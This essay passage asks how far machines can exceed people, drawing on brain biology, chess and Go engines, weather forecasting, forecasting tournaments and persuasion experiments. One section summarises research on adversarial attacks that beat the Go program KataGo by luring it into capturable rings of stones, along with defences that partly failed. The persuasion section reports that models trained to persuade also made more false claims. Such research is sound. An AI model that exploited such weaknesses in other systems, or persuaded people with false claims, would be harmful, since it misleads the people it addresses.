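- **Value discordance.** Evolution selects for passing on genes, and we want something else.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Natural selection had no way to make the change, but engineers do.

The test is about enhancing people, but it also works for machines, and all three explanations for why evolution didn't produce a better brain can apply. Our ancestors would have starved if their brains had used 200 watts, but a data centre can draw on a power station. Our ancestors left descendants by finding food, mates and allies, so evolution didn't select for abilities such as factoring large numbers. Evolution also had to build brains out of cells, through small changes that were each useful or at least harmless, so it couldn't switch to metal wires, which carry signals at half the speed of light.

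*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a 2017 reply to Kelly and Hoel by the blogger Kaura, gives more biological detail. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to help people process complex information, but ours are already close to the size at which they start misfiring at random. Long connections between distant brain areas also seem to matter for general intelligence, but they take a lot of resources and carry signals slowly. A likeable person can often benefit from other people's intelligence instead of having more of their own, but people then have to combine what they know through speech, which is a very slow connection between brains.

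Kaura accepts that no mind can be best at everything but uses this trade-off to argue against a human-scale ceiling. Human brains have to do a great deal that a machine doesn't, such as running a body and managing a social life, so a machine can give up many abilities to improve at others. I think this is the most useful point in the exchange because it starts from Hoel's own principle.

The argument doesn't establish how far above human performance the limit is. Kaura concedes that machines will face their own trade-offs and that nobody knows where those will arise. A simpler reason to doubt that evolution stopped at a maximum is that humans may just be the first species clever enough to accumulate technology, as a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* suggested. Civilisation would then have appeared as soon as any species could manage it. Cannell agreed that, on this view, our existence is little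 evidence about the limits of biology.

### Why are some people good at everything?

Hoel compared mental abilities to sliders, where raising one usually lowers others, and cited savants, who are brilliant at one thing and often struggle with others. Kaura replied that in most people the abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in one ability requires a loss in another.

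However, a trade-off can exist in every individual and still not show up in a comparison between individuals. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that this happens when people differ enough in some shared resource. Suppose each person has a budget *C* to divide between two abilities, and *d* measures how far they favour the first:

*A* = *C*/2 + *d* and *B* = *C*/2 − *d*.

Suppose *A* is half the budget plus *d*, and *B* is half the budget minus *d*. For a given budget, raising *A* by a point lowers *B* by a point. But if budgets have a standard deviation of 20, and *d* varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between *A* and *B* is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6. Rich people often have both bigger houses and better cars for the same reason, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car.

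One such resource may be the quality of the brain's wiring. People with higher general intelligence tend to use less brain energy on easy tasks, and Del Giudice and Crespi attribute this partly to nerve fibres in better condition, which carry signals with less noise and less energy. If so, most people's brains are some way below even the best that human biology allows.

The correlation doesn't show where the trade-off frontier is, though. It would still be 0.6 if everyone's scores were ten times higher, and it would be 0.6 whether the best possible machine scored slightly more than the best person or a thousand times as much. The finding that abilities differ more from one another in people with high general intelligence doesn't locate the frontier either. It could mean that trade-offs start to matter near the top of the human range, but Del Giudice and Crespi caution that it may depend on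 peculiarities of human minds and not apply to artificial ones.

### Which advantages grow with computing power?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with more or better computers. Some mainly let a system do more work, while others can also make the work better. Unlike their list, the table separates these two effects.

| Advantage | More work | Better work |
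|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reads several books in seconds | Only if it makes good use of what it reads |
| Faster processing | Finishes the same reasoning sooner | Can fit a longer chain of reasoning in before a deadline |
| Larger working memory | Spends less time looking things up | Can compare facts that no person could keep in mind together |
| Moving between computers | Runs wherever there are free chips | Can switch to more powerful hardware |
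| Exact copying | Turns one worker into thousands | Only if someone can pick out the best results |
| Sharing experience | Only one copy has to learn each lesson | Every copy can draw on what all of them have learned |

Copying improves quality most when answers are easy to check. If one attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 1,000 are almost certain to. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts may be far from independent. Adding copies also doesn't help if the problem is beyond all of them.

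Shared experience is probably the advantage that people are least able to imitate. If 1,000 copies of a surgical robot each work for a year and pool what they learn, each ends up with up to 1,000 years of experience, compared with perhaps 40 for a human surgeon. The benefit is smaller if the operations are all alike. Genewein and colleagues also note that watching someone else's decisions doesn't always teach a learner what would result from its own.

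Cannell doubts that brain-sized networks would run much faster than people. In his example, holding one such network in memory takes about 1,000 GPUs, which then run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed instead of one copy 1,000 times faster. But his argument is about networks as large as a brain, which he estimates has about 200 trillion synapses. The language model DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of that, and language models already read far faster than people.

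More capacity could even have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep, simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may not need such models and so may never learn to form them. Shereshevsky's trouble with faces fits this pattern. Genewein and colleagues think machines get at least some of our abstractions from training on human writing, but are unsure whether they get enough.

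Genewein and colleagues doubt that AI will plateau near human level, at least if groups of AI systems working together count as well as single systems. A group can benefit from copying even if no single member is much cleverer than a person. They expect any plateau to come from diminishing returns or limits on computing power. They conservatively estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, ten more years at that rate would add ten equal steps. How far that would take AI beyond people depends on the size of each step.

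## How far above people have machines gone in games?

Games are where researchers can best measure how far machines exceed people, because players of every strength compete under the same rules and their results fit on one scale. For a few games we also know what perfect play would achieve, so we can sometimes measure how far the machine still falls short of it.

### Turning ratings into results

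Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when the player does worse. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
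| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.990 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, put most amateur chess players' ratings between 1000 and 2000, and note that usually fewer than five people in the world are rated above 2800. An amateur rated 1600 can therefore expect about one point from 1,000 games against a player rated 2800.

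The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change its predictions. Elo ratings therefore measure how far apart players are in strength, but not how far any of them is from perfect play.

### Games with a known best result

Solving a game means finding a strategy that guarantees the best possible result, whatever the opponent does. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta did this for checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The best human play was already close to perfect. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player, lost only a handful of games in about forty years, though his human opponents must have failed to exploit some of his mistakes.

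Another Alberta group essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, in 2015. Because the cards are hidden and luck matters, a perfect strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average. Its program would lose, on average, at most about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour against it, 12 hours a day for 70 years, couldn't reliably tell it from a perfect player.

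Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions, was not solved until Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that it too is a draw with perfect play. Programs had surpassed people long before. *OLIVAW* (2021) reports that the best programs already beat people systematically, although nobody knew a perfect strategy for the whole game. These programs played only the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly, and in the middle of the game they relied on searching hundreds of millions of positions per move.

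Nobody has solved chess, but we know perfect play for positions with few pieces. Programmers start from final positions such as checkmates and work backwards, recording the result of every position in a *tablebase*. Anderson and colleagues used a tablebase for up to six pieces to check 880,000 positions from top international tournaments and 24.6 million from an internet chess server. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

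How often people blundered depended heavily on *β*, the share of legal moves that were blunders. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

blunder rate = *β*/(*c* − (*c* − 1)*β*).

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. It was about 15 for the online amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, and it would be 1 for someone who moved at random. The table gives the blunder rates calculated from the formula.

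| Legal moves that are blunders | Random mover | Online amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Time pressure explains some of the difference between the two groups, since many of the online games allowed each player only three minutes. But even the tournament players would blunder about once in twelve tries in the most dangerous of these positions. A player facing ten such positions would have a 58% chance of blundering at least once. When 90% of the available moves were blunders, players rated 2700 made more errors than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

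An engine (a chess program) that can look up the tablebase makes no errors in these endings. In other positions, even the best engines make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learned by self-play, failed to find a forced checkmate in a famous puzzle after analysing 60 million positions, according to *Chess AI* (2021). It had spent 92.5% of its search on a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a game against Stockfish, another top engine, in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional engine, which searches more moves less selectively, would typically find it almost at once. The Spectator describes a position that Stockfish rated as almost certainly winning because it had missed a resource that Leela found.

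Perfect play doesn't always get the highest score against imperfect opponents. In a game that is a draw under perfect play, a program can make no mistakes and still only draw against a beginner. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) addresses this by favoring draws in which the opponent will probably find it hard to avoid losing. A program built to score as high as possible in a tournament against people would do the same, so it would need information about human mistakes as well as the game.

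### Chess engines against the best people

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, in 2014. Stockfish is rated much higher on every engine list, though its exact rating varies between lists. The figures below come from Chess Engines Diary (2025); CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines; and Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. The last column assumes that human and engine ratings are on the same scale and that the human scores points only from draws.

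| List | Stockfish's rating | Lead over 2882 | Games the human needs per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess Engines Diary, December 2025 | 3759 | 877 | about 80 |
| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | 3792 | 910 | about 95 |
| CCRL Chess324, September 2026 | 3829 | 947 | about 120 |
| CCRL Fischer Random, September 2026 | 4093 | 1,211 | about 530 |

Chess324 and Fischer Random are chess variants that shuffle the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Stockfish 18 is rated 264 points higher on one variant's rating list than on the other's, so an engine's rating means little unless we know which opponents and conditions produced it.

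Engine and human rating scales may not match, because engines get their ratings by playing other engines and hardly ever play rated people. Researchers therefore often have to connect the scales indirectly. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested a version of Leela that scored 59% against a limited version of Stockfish, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 63 points. The paper added this lead to someone else's estimate of that Stockfish's rating on the human scale and got about 3050 for Leela, so any error in the estimate carries over. But only a large mismatch between the scales would change the conclusion that engines are far stronger than people. Even if the blitz list overrated Stockfish by 300 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect only about three points from 100 games.

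Games at odds, in which the engine starts without a piece, give a more direct comparison. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches between the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and versions of Leela adapted for such games. Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz (fast chess) when Leela started without a knight, and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match of even faster games when it started without its queen.

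Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody who played with an accuracy below 97% beat Leela at rook odds, and that some people lost with 90–92%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 to outscore Leela over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Strong grandmasters and international masters tried and failed, according to the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026).

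People do much better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a different grandmaster's results against Leela at knight odds. He drew four and lost six of the ten games played with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. He won one and drew three of his other four games. Joel Benjamin, also a grandmaster, then won a knight-odds match at classical speed, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close.

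A player who starts a knight down should lose to perfect play, so Leela can win these games only because people make mistakes. The results are good evidence of how much people lose through mistakes in fast chess, but weaker evidence of how close Leela is to perfect play, because part of its success comes from special training in playing from behind.

### Go, with and without a handicap

Go programs passed the best people about twenty years after chess programs did. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play, starting from random moves, so it had no human examples to hold it back, unlike programs that learn by imitating people. DeepMind reported that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0.

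A larger version trained for 40 days reached 5185 on DeepMind's own rating scale. The version that had beaten Lee, one of the world's best players, a year earlier was rated 3739. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 1,446 points means the larger version would be expected to lose about one game in 4,000 against the earlier one.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The organisers gave Shin a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute moves during his turns.

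Shin lost the first game badly and won the next two. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), from Hong Kong, he began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and won by 11.5 points. An estimate like that assumes that both sides play like a strong program from then on, and Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap.

### How much room is left above the engines?

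Researchers have no perfect player to test chess engines against, so they can only estimate how far the best engines are from perfect. One clue is how often they lose to weaker engines. In Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* (2026), a January 2026 version of Stockfish won 8,937 of 27,000 games, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play. If so, Stockfish made at least one serious mistake in each loss, unless the game started from an opening that was already lost.

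We can also work out what a given error rate would mean in Elo points. Suppose a perfect player beats Stockfish in a fraction *x* of their games and draws the rest. Its expected score is (1 + *x*)/2, so its rating lead is

*D* = 400 log₁₀((1 + *x*)/(1 − *x*)).

If *x* is 5%, the same as Stockfish's loss rate in Schröder's test, the perfect player's lead over Stockfish is 17 points. The lead is 191 points if *x* is 50% and 511 if *x* is 90%. *x* is probably above 5%, since a perfect player would punish every losing mistake, but nobody knows by how much. Frequent draws also compress the rating scale near the top, so Stockfish could be 900 points above the best person and less than 200 below perfect play even if it made a losing mistake in half its games.

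In Go, people have usually guessed the distance in handicap stones. In a forum discussion, *Code Name* (2026), one poster attributes such a guess to Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. He reportedly said that against a perfect player he would be unsure of the result with two stones, fairly sure of winning with three, and willing to bet his life with four.

Shin needed about two stones against KataGo, so if the remark is right, KataGo is already close to perfect. But the remark was a guess, Shin's match lasted only three games, and KataGo had little time to compute its moves. Another program may also be better at giving handicaps. The forum thread *Anyone else looking forward to this?* describes a separate event in which people lost to a Go program with a five-stone handicap and won with a four-stone handicap. One poster suspected that the program's makers had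 trained it to set traps for humans.

A handicap also measures a program's strength only in the kinds of positions that arise in normal games. In other positions, KataGo turned out to be very far from perfect.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

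Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played its network's first choice without searching ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The fix hardly affected KataGo's normal play, with the repaired version winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

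A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a much deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best people, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

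The attacker scores 97.3% against KataGo, which by the Elo formula puts it 623 points higher. But it is a poor Go player, and it loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. A single rating works only if players who beat strong opponents also beat weak ones, which isn't true here.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine stones, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually unbeatable. Others have used the trick against several more strong programs, including FineArt and Leela Zero.

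### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

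In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one defence, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original network's design. They trained new attackers against each.

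| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, including newer attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used rings of some kind. The differences between them looked minor to people, who could defend against each about equally well, but training KataGo against one ring didn't reliably help it against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

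The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 version lost only 27% of games to the ring attacker at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. Another new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the version with nine rounds of training, but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

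KataGo is a clear example of a bounded system that is far above people on average but far from optimal. It can lose games that a perfect player would never lose, when its opponent captures a large ring-shaped group of its stones. KataGo also isn't better than people in every position, since an ordinary club player would see the danger to these groups and handle them better.

It isn't clear that KataGo's strength requires this weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go, unlike some other tasks, has no fundamental trade-off between performing well and resisting attacks, because resisting an attack is part of playing Go well. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions where it makes mistakes. If so, KataGo is below the trade-off frontier, and a better training method could remove the weakness without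 making KataGo worse at anything else.

### Practice that is cheap and exact

Games give machines unusually good conditions for learning. The rules never change, a computer can play a whole game in seconds, and the result is always clear. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. A professional who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000. A system learning to run a hospital can't replay the same winter a million times, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was good, if that ever becomes clear.

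We therefore can't infer from success in games how quickly, or whether, machines will get as far ahead in work where practice is slow and the goal is unclear. Weaknesses like KataGo's may also be harder to find in such work. An attacker in Go has only a few hundred legal moves each turn, yet the researchers needed a specially trained program to find a flaw that had gone unnoticed through years of public use.

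## On which tasks might people already be close to the limit?

A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will play it better. Some researchers think people are also close to the limit on some more important tasks, because luck or missing information limits everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

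In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines dominate chess because people are slow, but that speed matters much less in most real work. In forecasting and persuasion, they expect a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because events are partly random. They think people already perform close to the limit this error sets.

### Chance and missing information

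The *Brier score* measures how far a probability forecast was from what actually happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. If the chance is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. The best possible forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average. Someone who compares 0.22 with a perfect score of 0 would overestimate the room for improvement, which is only 0.01.

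The unavoidable part of a forecaster's error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an event has a 70% chance on public information, and a private poll would raise that to 95% two times in three and lower it to 20% otherwise. The average is still 70%, but anyone who has seen the poll can expect a Brier score of 0.085 instead of 0.21, where lower is better. Much of what looks like chance may be missing information. If that information has been recorded, a machine that reads more than anyone else could achieve a lower error than people can.

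Nobody can observe *p* for a one-off event, so we have to estimate the floor indirectly. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football and 6% for film takings. If people with money at stake can improve so little on a simple model, they may already be close to the limit.

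Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. In the football data, the markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier scale. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat the same constant forecast by 0.13. So a limit estimated from football doesn't apply to world events.

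He also guesses where the limit might be, on a scale where the average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. From three loose analogies with past improvements in forecasting and chess, he gets maximums of 56, 65 and 85. If a market stood at 50% on something that was going to happen, forecasters at those levels would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%. The guesses vary too much to be very useful as measurements, but they show that a forecaster could be clearly better than any person and still be unsure about most things.

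### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a *chaotic* system, small errors in our knowledge of the present grow exponentially, even if the laws are known exactly and nothing is random. If an error starts at *e* and doubles every *T* days, it reaches the largest tolerable size, *E*, after

*t* = *T* log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Suppose our temperature readings are off by 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is worthless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, so forecasts are useful for up to 12 days. Readings ten times as accurate would add only 6.6 days, and readings a thousand times as accurate would add 20.

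Readings a thousand times more accurate would still cut the error on day 12 from 6.4 degrees to 0.0064. That makes the forecaster a thousand times better if we measure error on a given day, but less than three times better if we measure how far ahead the forecasts are useful.

Weather prediction may have a stricter limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out that small eddies change faster than large ones. Suppose errors take a week to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, half a week to spread from the next size down to the medium-sized ones, and so on, halving each time. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, never exceeds 14, however small the eddy in which the error begins. In that case, better measurements could never extend forecasts beyond two weeks, which is roughly the limit meteorologists usually give for day-to-day weather.

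Two weeks may be the limit for useful weather forecasts, but people can't forecast nearly that far ahead unaided. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and the result, which he published in 1922, was wildly wrong. Computers now produce useful forecasts more than a week ahead by solving the equations of physics.

Machine learning has improved on physics-based weather forecasts. DeepMind trained GenCast on 40 years of past weather and tested it on 2019, which was not in the training data. It beat the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. The European Centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.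 Learned models still do worse on record-breaking extremes and rely on physics-based systems to estimate current weather. So far, they have mostly improved accuracy within the two-week horizon.

### Opponents who adapt

In rock, paper, scissors, anyone from a child to a supercomputer will break even in the long run against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability. If the opponent instead plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each, a player who always plays paper will win 40% of rounds and lose 30% on average, until the opponent notices and adjusts.

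If a trading program discovers that a share rises every Friday, its own buying on Thursday pushes up Thursday's price and weakens the pattern. In tasks like trading, the other participants determine the limit on performance, which falls as they improve. A machine could be far ahead of human traders for a few years and then make almost nothing because its rivals have bought similar machines.

### Have machines passed the best forecasters?

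AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, but there is no good evidence yet that they are ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of statistics on subjects such as the economy and conflict. According to Epoch AI, the overall score adjusts for difficulty and runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

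In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. The institute projected parity for late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives an overall score of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for Lightning Rod's own model, which was then in fourth place.

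The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, has raised other objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on market questions in spring 2026. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, need only a database and aren't the sort of novel problem the company's clients bring.

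ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price along with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than that price, and none reliably did better. A program that copied the price would have outscored most of them, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement.

Metaculus's tournaments are a better test, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, ten professionals and the ten best of 173 bots answered 99 shared questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and IPOs. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each group's answers into a team forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season, where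 zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Chance could easily explain the last two gaps. For spring, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. Narrowing the margin to one point either way would take nearly 1,300 questions instead of 99, so these tournaments could easily fail to detect a small lead on either side. The professionals remain stronger as individuals. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

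Bots did better in some other results. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot was leading another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, on 20 August, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but such stories may be unrepresentative because people whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about them at conferences.

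There is also some evidence that market prices are not the limit. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts from the day before the election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But Senate races tend to swing together, so these 16 amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

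Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, predicts that it will fail. The bots narrowed the professionals' lead by 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but by only one more point by the summer. We would see this pattern if both teams were close to the limit, but we might also see it if the bots were about to overtake the professionals. A few more seasons should make it clearer which is happening.

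### Is persuasion different?

The experiments on persuasion are less favourable to the prediction. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people took part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that did not end in a tie. Without that information it had no reliable advantage.

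In a study with 1,242 participants, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers, and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded about eight percentage points more often. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, though the more persuasive versions also made more false claims. So neither ordinary people nor ordinary models were at the limit of persuasion.

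Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated evidence of this kind. They point out that people risk nothing by saying they agree with a claim, and that in one earlier test the most anyone gave up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. The quiz is a somewhat better test because people who accepted wrong answers lost money, but the amounts were small and people didn't know they were acting against their interests. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants. Nobody has run a controlled comparison between a model and persuaders such as experienced fraudsters with large sums at stake, and it would be hard to run one ethically.

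### Long-term strategy

In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied similar reasoning to strategy. They expected AI to far exceed people at tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, such as writing code, but to have little advantage in planning over years, as the head of a company or country must. Over such periods, they argued, chaos and missing information outweigh the gains from better reasoning, and human leaders can use AI tools for the short-term work.

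The temperature example supports the first step, since a thousandfold improvement in accuracy extended the horizon by only 20 days. But a strategist can do well in the distant future without predicting it. For example, a sailor who can't forecast next month's wind can still win a long race by adjusting the sails a little better than the other sailors every hour.

Small short-term advantages can add up. If one of two rivals has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests with equal stakes, it has about an 89% chance of winning more than half of them. Real decisions are less independent, and a few may matter more than all the rest. The advantage also disappears if the other side has equally good short-term tools, which is probably the stronger part of Barak and Edelman's case. Forecasting tournaments can't settle the matter, because most of their questions resolve within months.

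### Can anyone model a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that general AI is impossible. Their argument relies on the idea of an *ergodic* process, in which following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

The opposite happens in a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about half the rounds and so loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a few enormous winners bring the average holding to about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

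Landgrebe and Smith argue that minds, societies and nature in general are not ergodic, so the future keeps departing from any data we have collected. Machine learning guarantees good results only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. They conclude that nobody can adequately model such systems, and computers can only run models. They accept that minds are entirely physical and that partial models can work, as when language models get most syntax right.

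A system can perform well without a guarantee that it will. No weather model captures the whole atmosphere, but the forecasts are still useful, and a partial model is enough to beat people if theirs is worse. People, too, can learn only from past experience. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, but this doesn't explain why a program couldn't do the same. A program can outperform a brain without modeling one, as KataGo does in Go.

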